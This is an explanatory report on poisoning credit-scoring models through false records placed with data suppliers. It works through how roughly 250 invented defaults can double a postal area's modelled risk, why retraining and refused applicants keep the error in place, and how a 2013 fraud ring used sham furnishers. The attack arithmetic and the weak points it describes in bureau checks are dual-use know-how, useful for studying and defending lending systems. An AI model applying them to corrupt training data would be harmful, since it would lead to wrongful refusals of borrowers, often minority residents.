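# Poisoned Data in Credit Scoring: How False Records from Outside Suppliers Can Mislead Lending Models, and How They Might Be Detected

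## How lenders train credit models and where outside data come in

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a loan. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use it to decide whom to accept, how much to lend and what to charge. The estimates are based on records of past loans, and many of those records come from credit bureaus, data brokers and other outside firms that collect and sell information on consumers.

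Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of records to change what a statistical model learns from them. In lending, someone could place false records with an outside data supplier to make a lender's model rate people from one postal area, or in one type of employment, as worse risks than they are. Whether that could work depends on how lenders build their models and which records they take from which suppliers.

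### From past loans to a probability of default

Lenders train a credit model on a table in which each row, or training record, describes one past loan or applicant. Most columns hold features, the facts the model uses, such as income, postal area or time with the current employer. One column holds the label, which is either repaid or defaulted. Lenders differ on what counts as a default. For low-risk card customers, a bad account normally means payments 90 days or more overdue, a write-off, a history of late payment or an adverse public record, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for bank examiners. The chapter's text dates from March 2007.

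According to the same chapter, a normal sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and often far more. If a sample had 1,000 real defaults, adding 100 false ones would make one in eleven of its bad accounts false. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so modellers have to infer labels for them. One common way is to look up how these people repaid other lenders, which already brings in outside records.

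Logistic regression is the traditional way of turning the table into a model. It sets

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where p is the probability of default (the chance that an applicant will fail to repay within a set period, for example 24 months), each x is a feature and each b is a weight. A yes-or-no feature such as "self-employed" enters as 1 or 0. If its weight is 0.69, self-employment doubles the odds of default, and an applicant who would otherwise stand at 5% comes out at about 9.5%.

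A computer picks the weights that make the labels in the table most probable. Nothing in that procedure separates a true record from a false one. For a yes-or-no feature x, the best-fitting weights also satisfy

Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

where the sum runs over all training records and y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. In words: among the records that have the feature, the average estimated probability of default equals the share that the table lists as defaults. So suppose that a segment (a group of records that share feature values, such as one postal area) has its own yes-or-no feature. If false defaults push up its recorded default rate, the model's average estimate for it rises to match. Many modellers add a penalty on large weights, which loosens the match without removing it.

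Many lenders now use boosted decision trees instead. A decision tree sorts records by a series of questions, such as whether income is below 30,000 or the applicant has been in the job for less than a year, and gives each final group its own estimate. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up the results. Such a model can pick up combinations, such as temporary workers in one postal area, that a logistic regression misses unless the modeller writes them in. This improves accuracy when the combination is real, but it also means the model can learn a false pattern from false records about a narrow group.

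The lender then sets a cut-off. If it rejects everyone above 8%, the self-employed applicant passes at 5% and fails at 9.5%, although her finances have not changed. Before the model goes into use, someone independent of its design tests it, often on data the modeller held back from the sample. If false records are spread throughout the sample, the held-back data contain them too.

Credit models become less accurate as the economy, the population and the lender's markets change. Lenders respond by moving the cut-off, buying a newer model or retraining, which means fitting the model again with new records. During retraining, a supplier's latest records, true or false, can alter the model's weights.

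### Who supplies the data

A lender's own loan book is usually its most reliable source of training data, since the lender observed the repayments itself. But a lender that is new, or is entering a new market, has few past loans to learn from, and the FDIC notes that modellers may take their sample from outside the bank. Lenders can buy loan histories or join a pool in which several lenders share theirs. Both sources supply complete training records, including the labels.

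Credit bureaus keep files on consumers' debts and repayments. The three large ones in the United States are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Furnishers, the companies that report borrowers' accounts to a bureau, usually send monthly updates on balances, types of credit and payment histories. When someone applies for credit, the lender can use their file for features about them. To build a model, the lender can also get old files on many people from a bureau, along with records of their later repayment, which serve as labels.

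A furnisher's reporting practices can change a score even when the furnisher means no harm. The FDIC reports that some banks did not send credit limits to the bureaus. A scoring model might then use the customer's highest past balance in place of the missing limit, which makes the customer appear to be near the limit and lowers the score.

Lenders mostly use other suppliers when someone applies for credit. Bank-account aggregators fetch balances and transactions from an applicant's accounts with the applicant's permission. Income and employment verifiers confirm pay and job, often from payroll records. According to the underwriting chapter of FDIC (2024), some lenders' guidelines call for income verification, for example when the income comes from self-employment or bonuses. Data brokers sell address histories, property records, court records and much else.

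| Source | What it sends | Labels? | What false data change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's own loans | Applications and repayments | Yes | The model, at retraining |
| Purchased or pooled loan histories | Complete past loans | Yes | The model, at retraining |
| Credit bureau | Debts and payment histories | Yes, if old files go into a training sample | One applicant's score, or the model |
| Bank-account aggregator | Balances and transactions | Normally no | One applicant's score |
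| Income or employment verifier | Pay, employer, job status | Normally no | One applicant's score |
| Data broker | Addresses, property and court records | Normally no | One applicant's score |

A false salary from a verifier can lead a lender to refuse one person, but does not change the model. A false default in a purchased loan history harms nobody until the lender next retrains the model, when it shifts the estimate for everyone in the segment, including people whose own records are correct.

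Data from feature suppliers eventually enters the training set. A lender keeps the facts on which it based a decision and adds the outcome a year or two later, so a false salary used in the decision becomes part of a training record. The record's label, however, comes from the lender's own books, so someone who controls only the features cannot invent defaults. They would have to attach the chosen feature to people who are likely to default anyway, which is harder. If the false feature leads the lender to refuse the loan, there is no repayment outcome to record.

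Outside data can also reach banks less visibly, through the models and scores they buy from vendors and bureaus. The FDIC observes that vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas or assumptions. A lender may use a bought score as a single feature in its own model. If false records misled the vendor's model, the lender would receive a distorted score and have no records to inspect.

### What counts as data poisoning

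The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. Availability poisoning degrades the whole model. A lender's model would rank applicants badly, and ordinary accuracy measures would usually show it. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few chosen cases, such as one applicant who wants approval. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond to a hidden trigger, such as an odd combination of employer and loan amount that it learns to treat as safe. The attacker has to put the trigger in both the training records and the later application.

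Subpopulation poisoning, the type that fits the concern about postal areas and employment types, changes the model's decisions for one group and leaves the rest almost unchanged. NIST notes that an attacker can do this to tabular data by mislabeling records, that it takes little knowledge of the model, and that the number of false records needed grows in proportion to the size of the group. A small postal area would therefore need few. The result is a spurious association, which is a link between a feature and the outcome that exists in the training data but not in the world.

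Lying about income differs from poisoning because it falsifies one application to a model that is already in use. Researchers also study a more calculated version, in which software searches for changes to an application that will mislead the model. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested this on peer-to-peer loans, which individual investors fund through a website. The model's AUC, the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, fell from 0.906 to between 0.865 and 0.872, depending on the method. One method cut the share of defaulters that the model flagged from 76% to 60%. The model itself had not changed, so correct applications would have restored the original result, whereas a poisoned model continues to make mistakes even when applicants are honest.

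Even without an attacker, honest error and historical bias can do the same damage as poisoning. A furnisher's software fault may mark good accounts as overdue. Accurate records can also reflect past unfairness, as when lenders charged one neighbourhood higher rates and more people there defaulted as a result. The fitting procedure processes poisoned, mistaken and biased records in the same way, so a skewed weight does not prove that anyone attacked the model. Tampering with the finished model is a separate matter because it requires access to the systems of the lender or the model's vendor.

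An attacker who poisons data through a supplier needs no such access. NIST lists control of training data and control of the model as distinct capabilities, and write access to a source gives only control of training data. The attacker does not even need to see the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, explain that an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, design false records against the substitute and use them on the target. In their cruder opening example, a company floods a mailbox with spam that contains a competitor's name, until the spam filter starts to discard the competitor's genuine emails.

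An attacker with write access to a data source can affect the model only if the lender trains on that source and the false records pass whatever checks the lender runs. He also has to wait for the lender to retrain the model, probably without knowing when that will be.

### Confirmed cases and the state of research

Searches of the web and research literature on 4 December 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning a lending model through a data supplier. The searches covered incident databases only through general web search, so they could have missed an entry.

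Data poisoning has happened outside lending. Cinà and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements from them. They also cite a group of extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes a covert trade in feeding false data to large language models but does not mention lending.

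Some accounts of poisoned credit models are hypothetical but easy to mistake for real cases. A training exercise from Nexus SecOps describes a fictional bank with a named credit model, 15,000 applications a day and a weekly retraining schedule. A course by the security company Dreadnode has a "Real-World Example" of a poisoned credit-scoring model that begins "Imagine an adversary". Intruders have broken into credit-data suppliers, but American Banker's *How hackers stole vendor data on 6 million car buyers*, on the breach at 700Credit, reports stolen data but no altered records.

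There is also no usable figure for how often data poisoning occurs in general. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's page and so a weak source, states that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked had one. The lack of known cases in lending is hard to interpret. In a lender's reports, a poisoned segment would look much like a segment with poor credit, and lenders keep their models confidential, so an attack could go unnoticed or unreported. But a criminal who can write to credit files could make money more simply by improving particular files and borrowing against them. This is some reason to think that attacks on a whole segment are rare, though it has little bearing on attackers who want to do harm rather than profit.

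The financial industry treats the risk as real. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes data poisoning in its catalogue of AI risks. The entry lists credit references among the outside feeds that an attacker could compromise, along with market data and the watchlists that banks use against money laundering. It also warns about systems that keep learning from new data without adequate validation, and about discriminatory loan approvals. It cites no incident at a lender, so it is evidence only of what the industry fears.

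There is little research on data poisoning in lending itself. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on AI in finance and sorts them into seventeen types. It describes how an attacker might reverse the labels that show whether chosen borrowers defaulted, so that a credit model approves bad risks or refuses good ones. But none of the eight data-poisoning experiments it describes in detail used loan records. In one of the closest, which used insurance claims, swapping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds that a model caught from 88% to 47%.

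In another of the eight, which concerns retraining, the attacker added a few false records in every round, and the error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. If a credit model behaved like that, a lender that compared each version only with the one before might not notice the problem for a long time. But the data were artificial points in two dimensions, and the claim that the method carries over to models of credit default is the survey's inference and was not tested. Zeng and colleagues list slow manipulation across updates among the problems that researchers understand poorly, and they add that many defences have been tested only on simplified benchmarks.

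Newer work has not closed the gap. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tests an attack on logistic regression, lenders' traditional method, using eight public datasets. Its example of financial prediction is the direction of the S&P 500 share index. The attack needs features on a continuous scale, so the experiments keep only numeric features and exclude categories such as postal area or type of employment.

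## A worked example: false defaults tied to a postal code and an employment type

This example uses a fictional lender and invented figures. The lender has 100,000 training records. Of these, 2,000 come from one postal area and include 200 defaults, a rate of 10%. The other 98,000 include 4,900 defaults, a rate of 5%. The area is therefore riskier than average, and an accurate model would reflect that.

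The lender buys some of its loan histories from a data supplier. Someone with write access to the supplier's system adds about ten false loans a month to the feed, all of them defaults in this one area. After 24 months there are 250. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume no genuine records arrive in the meantime.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the area | 2,000 | 2,250 |
| Defaults in the area | 200 | 450 |
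| Default rate in the area | 10% | 20% |
| Default rate elsewhere | 5% | 5% |
| Default rate overall | 5.1% | 5.3% |

The false records make up 0.25% of the file but 56% of the area's defaults. They do so much damage because they are concentrated. If the attacker scattered the same 250 records at random over the whole file, about five would land in the area, and its default rate would rise from 10% to 10.2%. By comparison, *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) tested credit models on data with 30% and 50% of the labels swapped.

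### What a logistic regression learns

Start with a regression that has a single yes-or-no feature, which is 1 for applicants in the area and 0 for everyone else. Its estimate for each group equals the group's recorded default rate, so the weight on the area is the difference between the two log-odds:

Before: log(0.10 / 0.90) − log(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.197 + 2.944 ≈ 0.75

After: log(0.20 / 0.80) − log(0.05 / 0.95) = −1.386 + 2.944 ≈ 1.56

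Put differently, living in the area multiplies the odds of default by 2.1 in the original model and by 4.75 in the poisoned one.

A working model also uses many other features, such as income, debts and payment history. An applicant whose other features would give her a 4% predicted risk of default if she lived elsewhere gets 8.1% in this area with the original weight and 16.5% with the poisoned one. A lender with a 12% cut-off would therefore approve her with the original weight but refuse her with the poisoned one. The same is true of every resident whose other features would give a risk between 2.8% and 6.1% elsewhere. With either weight, the lender approves residents below that range and refuses those above it.

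The attacker does not need all 250 records for this. The 46th false default, in the fifth month, raises the area's recorded rate above 12%, so a lender that retrained after that would already refuse a typical resident. A penalty on large weights would not help much, because 2,250 records look like solid evidence. Chance alone would rarely produce a rate outside 8.7% to 11.3% in 2,000 records from an area with a true rate of 10%.

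Making the area look safer by adding records is much harder. To lower its default rate from 10% to the 5% found elsewhere, the attacker would need to add 2,000 false repaid loans, so that its 200 defaults are 5% of 4,000 records. This is eight times as many false records as it took to double the rate. In general, raising the rate of a segment of n records from r to s takes n(s − r)/(1 − s) false defaults, while lowering it from r to s takes n(r − s)/s false repaid loans. The second formula divides by s, which is small because default rates are low.

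This asymmetry holds only for added records. If the attacker can reverse the labels on existing loans, as in the attack that Zeng and colleagues describe, halving the area's rate takes 100 reversals and doubling it takes 200.

### Adding employment type

Now suppose that all 250 false records also list the borrower as self-employed. The area has 300 genuine self-employed borrowers, of whom 30 defaulted, the same 10% rate as everyone else there. Adding the false records brings the count to 280 defaults in 550 records, or 51%. Suppose also that 14,700 of the 98,000 borrowers elsewhere are self-employed and default at the usual 5% rate. In the genuine data, self-employment is therefore unrelated to default once the area is known.

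The effect of the false records depends on the type of model. A decision tree can give self-employed residents of the area their own estimate by splitting first on area and then on employment type. A regression with one weight for each feature has to match the recorded default rates for the whole area (20%) and for all self-employed people (6.7%) by adding the two weights. Fitting this regression to the four groups gives the estimates in the last column below.

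| Group | True rate | Recorded rate, which a tree can match | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, in the area | 10% | 51% | 23% |
| Employees, in the area | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Self-employed, elsewhere | 5% | 5% | 6.0% |
| Employees, elsewhere | 5% | 5% | 4.8% |

The tree makes an extreme error, but only about one small group. The regression is less wrong about that group but harms people whose records were not falsified. At a 12% cut-off, it also rejects typical employees in the area, where the training records include 1,700 employees and 300 self-employed people. Elsewhere, a self-employed applicant whose estimated default risk was 11% is now rated at about 13%, which is above the cut-off.

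An actual model might give an estimate below 51%, because real trees are limited in how finely they can divide the data and boosting usually pulls estimates for small groups partway towards the average. But a group of 550 records is not especially small. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which models loans from the US online lender LendingClub, uses the first three digits of the postal code as a feature and gives any value with at least 25 training records its own column.

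### Why these two features absorb the false defaults

A careful attacker would make the false borrowers look ordinary in every other way, perhaps by copying incomes and loan amounts at random from genuine records. About 125 of the false defaults would then fall in the lower-income half of the records and 125 in the upper half. Each half has about 50,000 records, so the recorded default rate in each rises by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the gap between them stays the same. Changing the weight on income could not account for the new defaults, and it would worsen the fit for the other 100,000 records. Only the area and employment columns distinguish the false defaults from the other records, so the fitting procedure changes the weights on those columns.

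Other types of model respond similarly. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that scores each label by multiplying together how often each feature value occurs with it. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) proves that adding a record to the training data of such a model raises the score of that record's label for people in the same group with the same features.

An attacker who carelessly gave all the false borrowers very low incomes would do less damage to the area, because the weight on income would absorb part of the effect. If the lender leaves location out of the model, the model cannot attribute the false defaults to the area unless another feature, such as local house prices, identifies it nearly as well. Without such a feature, the false defaults would raise everybody's estimate by about 0.2 percentage points.

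The lender may be better off without the feature. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, study this problem in criminal justice, where models predict arrests as a stand-in for crimes and police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others. They find that extra features generally still improve predictions of the true outcome when the errors in the labels are independent noise, but that including the neighbourhood can make those predictions worse when the errors depend on it. For a model that is linear in the feature, they prove that leaving the feature out helps whenever, after accounting for the other features, it is uncorrelated with the true outcome or its correlation with the true outcome has the opposite sign to its correlation with the recorded one.

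Self-employment meets that condition here, but postal area does not, because residents really do default more often. The lender would still do better to drop postal area. Without the feature, the model predicts a 5.3% default rate for residents, 4.7 points below the true rate of 10%. With it, the prediction is ten points too high. The lender cannot make this comparison because it has only the recorded labels and does not know the true rate. On those labels, the model with the area feature will look more accurate, even in a test on held-back records if they came from the same feed.

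### Why retraining does not remove the error

If the lender retrains every six months, the area's recorded default rate rises from 10% to 12.7%, 15.3%, 17.7% and finally 20%. Each retraining uses all the earlier false records plus about 60 new ones.

If the attacker then stops, new genuine loans would gradually dilute the false ones. But it would take 9,000 new loans, at the true default rate of 10%, to bring the recorded rate back to 12%, which is four and a half times the area's entire lending history. The false records would eventually drop out of the training data if the lender uses only the last few years of loans, but they would remain if it keeps everything.

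In any case, the lender will not make 9,000 loans in an area where it now refuses the typical applicant. Refused applicants have no repayment outcome, so they add nothing to the training data that could show the refusals were wrong. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have come back only if the judge releases him. In lending, most of the outcomes can be missing. The LendingClub file in *Hidden Tails* has 53,367 loans with a known outcome from 2012, and 337,277 rejected applications with none.

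How badly this blocks correction again depends on the model. With the regression, the safest residents still get loans. Suppose 1,000 of them would each have a 2% risk of default if they lived elsewhere. The poisoned model predicts that about 88 will default, but about 41 do. At the next retraining, that shortfall slightly lowers the weight on the area. This agrees with a point from the statistics literature, repeated in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), that logistic regression does not need correcting for the missing applicants if past acceptance depended only on features that the model includes. With a tree that puts the risk for self-employed residents at 51%, the lender refuses practically all of them. It therefore gets no such evidence, and the estimate stays the same for as long as the false records remain.

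Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, describe the closest case to this one, though the errors are accidental and there is no attacker. They use "censoring" to mean that a system keeps refusing a group through every retraining and so never learns the group's outcomes. One of their constructed examples has four groups of 100 people. In one group, 70 people would repay, but the data record 40% of those good outcomes as bad, so only 42 appear to repay. The best possible model for the recorded data refuses the entire group, and the refusals repeat in every later round.

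They also simulated a system over many rounds, starting from data that contained no good outcomes for a group that made up 15% of the population. The system never approved anyone in the group. Its AUC (how well it ranks applicants by risk) was 0.811 on the data it had collected, slightly better than the 0.795 of a system that started from representative data. On the whole population, its AUC was 0.660, against 0.756 for the other system. The data were artificial, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about real lenders. But the comparison shows how a lender could check its own accuracy figures and find nothing wrong.

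Mathematical results support the same conclusion. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove that when a lender's fixed cut-off refuses a group it should accept, choosing the rule that does best on the resulting data can leave the lender with a worse rule than it could have had. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on accepted cases can leave it arbitrarily far from the right model, even if the decisions don't affect how people behave.

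Lenders can fill the gap in several ways, some of which would make this error worse. A common method is to let the existing model label the refused applicants. If the lender marks 500 refused residents as defaults because their scores were above the cut-off, the area's recorded default rate rises from 20% to 35%. If it marks only the predicted share of them, 100 out of 500, the rate stays at 20% but is based on more records. Looking up how the refused applicants repaid other lenders is better, if other lenders accepted them and the false records did not come from the same bureau.

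The most reliable remedy is to lend to some applicants regardless of their score. In the example, 100 loans to randomly chosen residents would produce about ten defaults. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of seeing so few would be under 1%. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise recommend rules that give every type of applicant some chance of acceptance.

Approving applicants at random is costly. Kozodoi and colleagues analysed small loans in Spain from the online lender Monedo, which had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of those accepted in the normal way. Chien and colleagues consider the practice ethically doubtful because a randomly approved borrower who cannot repay ends up with a damaged credit record. The lender in the example also has little to gain. If it breaks even on borrowers with a 12% risk of default, those with a 10% risk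 are only slightly profitable, so it could go on refusing them for years without noticing the loss.

### Honest errors and thin credit files

Credit data contain many errors even without an attacker, and these errors harm some borrowers more than others. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to data on income, race and mortgages. They then tested how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. For people whose mortgage applications had failed, they used repayment of credit cards and car loans to measure default.

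The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Much of this was related to how much information was in the file. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Differences in the files, such as few accounts or a past default, explained about half of the gap. Using separate models for each group hardly narrowed it. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), a summary for general readers, adds that a single late payment from years ago can do outsized damage in a thin file.

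Noise of this kind makes the score less informative without pushing estimates consistently up or down, so actual default rates differ less between high and low scores than they should. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the result for individuals a "lottery of mistakes", because a model trained on noisy labels can be accurate on average and still be wrong about particular people, more or less at random. The paper's experiments concern medical predictions, but the argument is general. The 250 false defaults all push the estimate for the same group in the same direction, whereas noise that averages out over a large enough group would leave the area near 10%.

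The two problems are likely to compound each other. A resident with a long and spotless record might have an estimated default risk of 1% elsewhere, and the poisoned model raises it to 4.6%, still well within the cut-off. A thin file gives the model little information, so the estimate for a resident with one starts near the average of 5%, and the area's weight raises it to 20%. People with thin files would therefore make up a large share of those wrongly refused. Their files would also stay thin, because a refused applicant has no new loan to build a record with. Blattner and Nelson call this sort of persistence "credit score hysteresis".

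### Postal code as a proxy for race

Postal areas often differ in racial composition, so a weight on postal code can act partly as a weight on race even when race is not in the data. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) calls ZIP code a strong proxy for race and describes a hypothetical lender that builds a model from its own data to save the cost of credit reports and ends up weighting ZIP code heavily. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1980 court case over a credit scoring model at the oil company Amoco that gave low ratings to some ZIP codes in Atlanta. The plaintiff compared acceptance rates with the share of non-white residents, but the court did not find that enough to make her case.

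Standard credit scores are less exposed to this. Blattner and Nelson cite earlier work which found that the variables in typical scoring models are not proxies for race. The main components they list, such as the number of accounts and past defaults, do not include location. The risk is mostly in lenders' own models that add postal area as a feature.

In such a model, false defaults in one area can amount to discrimination by race. Suppose that 20% of the fictional lender's applicants belong to a minority, but 80% of those in the poisoned area do. The area then holds 8% of all minority applicants and 0.5% of the others, so minority applicants are sixteen times as likely to be caught in a wave of refusals there. The lender might not see this directly, because US lenders are generally not allowed to collect data on race except for mortgages. Sandy and colleagues, most of whom work for the consultancy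 Brattle, suggest testing with the racial make-up of ZIP codes instead, and try this on about 500,000 consumers in North Carolina.

Even a lender that found the disparity could easily misread it. Chien and colleagues point to redlining, the former US practice of refusing loans in certain, mostly Black, neighbourhoods, which left lenders with no repayment records for the people they turned away. A lender that finds a high weight on a minority neighbourhood may therefore attribute it to this familiar history and never check whether the recorded defaults behind it happened.

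## False accounts in credit files: the 2013 sham-credit case and synthetic identities

The worked example assumes that someone can put invented loans into a supplier's records and keep them there for two years. A fraud ring in New Jersey did something similar for longer. On 5 February 2013, federal prosecutors announced charges against 18 people over a credit card fraud that had cost lenders and businesses more than $200 million. The ring had set up companies that sent false records to the credit bureaus. It aimed to borrow money without repaying it, and any effect on lenders' models was a by-product.

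### How the ring gave invented people good credit

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* describes the scheme as prosecutors alleged it. Members of the ring made up a person, with forged identity documents and a new profile at the credit bureaus. They then sent the bureaus false information to make this person look like an excellent borrower. Finally, they borrowed as much as the resulting credit score allowed and repaid none of it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* calls this a "bust out" scheme, a common term for building up credit in good standing in order to borrow against it and not repay.

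The ring created the credit histories through dozens of sham companies that did little or no real business. As furnishers, the companies reported to the bureaus on invented people who supposedly owned or worked for them. The ring also used the companies' card terminals to run up charges on its own fraudulent cards and collect the money.

Some members fabricated credit accounts and sold them to others, who used them to raise their card limits. The ring also exploited the fact that a cardholder can add another person as an authorised user, whose credit file then inherits some of the cardholder's history. An invented person could therefore start out with a good record. Some of the good history was real, because the ring at first made payments on the cards responsibly to raise the scores, according to *Feds Bust Huge Credit Fraud Ring* (Bobkoff, 2013), a report for the US broadcaster NPR.

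The ring created more than 7,000 identities, obtained more than 25,000 cards and kept more than 1,800 mailing addresses. On average, each identity had three to four cards and about $29,000 in losses, and about four identities shared an address. The ring used at least 80 sham companies, according to American Banker's *Credit Card Crime Ring Stole $200 Million, Prosecutors Say*, and the fraud began in 2007 or earlier. The FBI made the arrests a little over 18 months into the investigation, so the ring had probably operated for about four years before the investigation began.

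The prosecutors did not say in their announcement what first drew attention to the ring, but they credited the card companies with helping investigators work out which accounts were real. Merchant processors, which handle card payments for shops, had noticed parts of the fraud earlier and shut down some of the sham companies' terminals, but the ring responded by founding new companies. Bill Kresse, who heads a centre for the study of fraud at Saint Xavier University, told NPR he would have expected a bank or card company to notice the pattern at some point.

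The prosecutions took almost five more years. Tahir Lodhi, whom prosecutors described as the leader, was sentenced to 80 months in prison, as the office reported in *Leader Of International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam Sentenced*. The last two of 22 defendants were sentenced to six months and one year in January 2018, according to its *Two Men Sentenced To Prison In International $200 Million Credit Card Fraud*. The claim about sham furnishers was only an allegation in 2013. Prosecutors repeated it after Lodhi had pleaded guilty, which makes it much more credible, but because he pleaded guilty, no trial tested the details in his case.

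### Why the bureaus accepted the records

Two months before the arrests, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), which described how the three large credit bureaus screened their data. According to the report, each bureau received records on more than 1.3 billion accounts a month from about 10,000 data suppliers, known as furnishers. A company that wanted to become a furnisher sent a letter of intent. The bureau then checked details such as its premises, telephone number, website and business licence, and sometimes hired outside investigators or asked for a test file.

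The bureaus generally required a new furnisher to report at least 100 to 200 active accounts a month. This minimum would keep out a fraudster with a handful of invented loans, but a ring with thousands of invented people could meet it. The attacker in the worked example, who adds ten loans a month, would need a furnisher that already reports many other loans.

Furnishers send their records in a standard format called Metro 2. The major bureaus still require it, according to *How to Take Control of Your Metro 2® Credit Reporting* (Arndt, 2026), written for the bureau Experian. The bureaus' software checks for blank fields, balances above the credit limit, duplicate accounts, new balances on closed accounts and departures from the furnisher's usual pattern. It then matches each record to a person using some combination of name, address, date of birth, telephone number and Social Security number.

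A well-formatted record of a loan that nobody made can pass all of these checks. The CFPB found that the bureaus did not ask consumers whether an account was theirs or inspect furnishers' books, and that they generally relied on furnishers to meet their legal duty of accuracy. It gave the example of a supposed credit repair firm that poses as a furnisher and reports fictitious loans that its customers repaid on time. The checks it describes would not stop a fictitious default either.

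The description is old, and the CFPB took much of it from the bureaus without verifying it. In its *Supervisory Highlights Consumer Reporting Special Edition* (2017), the CFPB reported that it had directed one or more credit reporting companies to strengthen their oversight of incoming data. A sham company may well find it harder to become a furnisher now, but that alone would not show a bureau whether a particular loan exists.

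The main way to correct a false record is for the consumer to dispute it. Consumers contacted the bureaus about 8 million times in 2011 to dispute records. The bureaus resolved 15% of account disputes themselves and passed the rest to the furnisher, which had to investigate and report back. The bureaus described each dispute to the furnisher with one or two numeric codes and added an explanation in only 26% of cases.

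Invented people never file disputes, and a real person who finds a false account that makes her credit record look better has little reason to file one. If a sham company furnished the disputed account, the bureau sends its query to the fraudster. Many real people would not notice a false record. The CFPB estimated that at least 40 million consumers a year obtained a copy of their file, at a time when each bureau had files on more than 200 million. People are more likely to check their files just after a lender refuses them, so false defaults would probably last longer in the files of invented people than in those of real ones.

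### Synthetic identities today

Fraud specialists call an invented borrower of this kind a synthetic identity. It can mix true and false details, such as a real person's Social Security number and a made-up name. *Distance from the Truth* (Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the US Federal Reserve defines the term broadly enough to cover fabricated companies too, and that in 2019 it used a case with the New Jersey ring's figures as an illustration.

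Estimates of the problem's size are poor. The credit bureau TransUnion put US lenders' exposure to synthetic identities at $3.2 billion in mid-2024. Lessard and colleagues, who work for the identity-verification company ChainIT, note that this figure is the outstanding balance on accounts that a vendor's model flags as synthetic. It includes any false alarms, leaves out whatever the model misses, and does not measure losses. They also cite FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, which counted about 1.6 million reports of identity-related suspicious activity in 2021, worth about $212 billion. Those reports cover suspected misuse of identity throughout the financial system, so they cannot show how many borrowers in a lender's training records do not exist.

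### Credit washing

Credit washing is the use of false disputes to remove true negative entries from a credit file. For instance, someone who has defaulted on a loan claims that an identity thief took it out. This can work, as the U.S. Department of Justice explained in a charge over credit repair services between about 2012 and February 2018, because the false claim exploits a procedure that protects genuine victims. They can use an identity theft report to have fraudulent entries removed from their credit files and to stop a company from collecting the debt. The charge alleges a conspiracy to defraud the consumers who sought help.

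Complaints about credit reporting rose from 46% of all complaints to the CFPB in 2016 to over 90% in 2024, according to Georgetown University's *Credit Reporting* (2025). Many appear to be form letters. FrankonFraud's *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (2026), a fraud blogger's analysis, counted 1,649,243 published complaints whose text exactly matched at least one other. Consumers or their agents sent 724,468 of these in 2025, up from 1,732 in 2015. Among letters that appeared in at least three states and on at least three dates, 90% named one of the three big bureaus, compared with 40% of the other complaints.

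The figures suggest that people now produce complaints in bulk, which makes the honest ones harder to pick out. The figures don't measure credit washing directly, because a real victim may copy a letter from an advice site, and a complaint to the regulator is not the same as a dispute with a bureau.

The bureaus sell products meant to help. In January, Equifax (2026) launched Credit Abuse Risk, a model that it says can detect patterns typical of credit washing and loan stacking (quickly applying for several loans with no intention of repaying). One sign is a sudden run of disputes over unpaid accounts. The announcement gives no figures for accuracy or false alarms, though Equifax offers to let lenders test the model on their own past data. False alarms matter here because a victim who discovers five fraudulent accounts on one day would also file a sudden run of disputes.

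### What the records do to a later model

An invented borrower can enter a lender's training data as a good customer or a bad one, depending on when the fraudster stops paying. Suppose the lender labels each loan by what happens in its first 24 months. If the fraudster makes every payment for 30 months before disappearing, the record's label is "repaid", and the model learns that profiles like this one are safe. If he disappears after 18 months, the label is "defaulted", and the model learns that some people with excellent histories suddenly stop paying.

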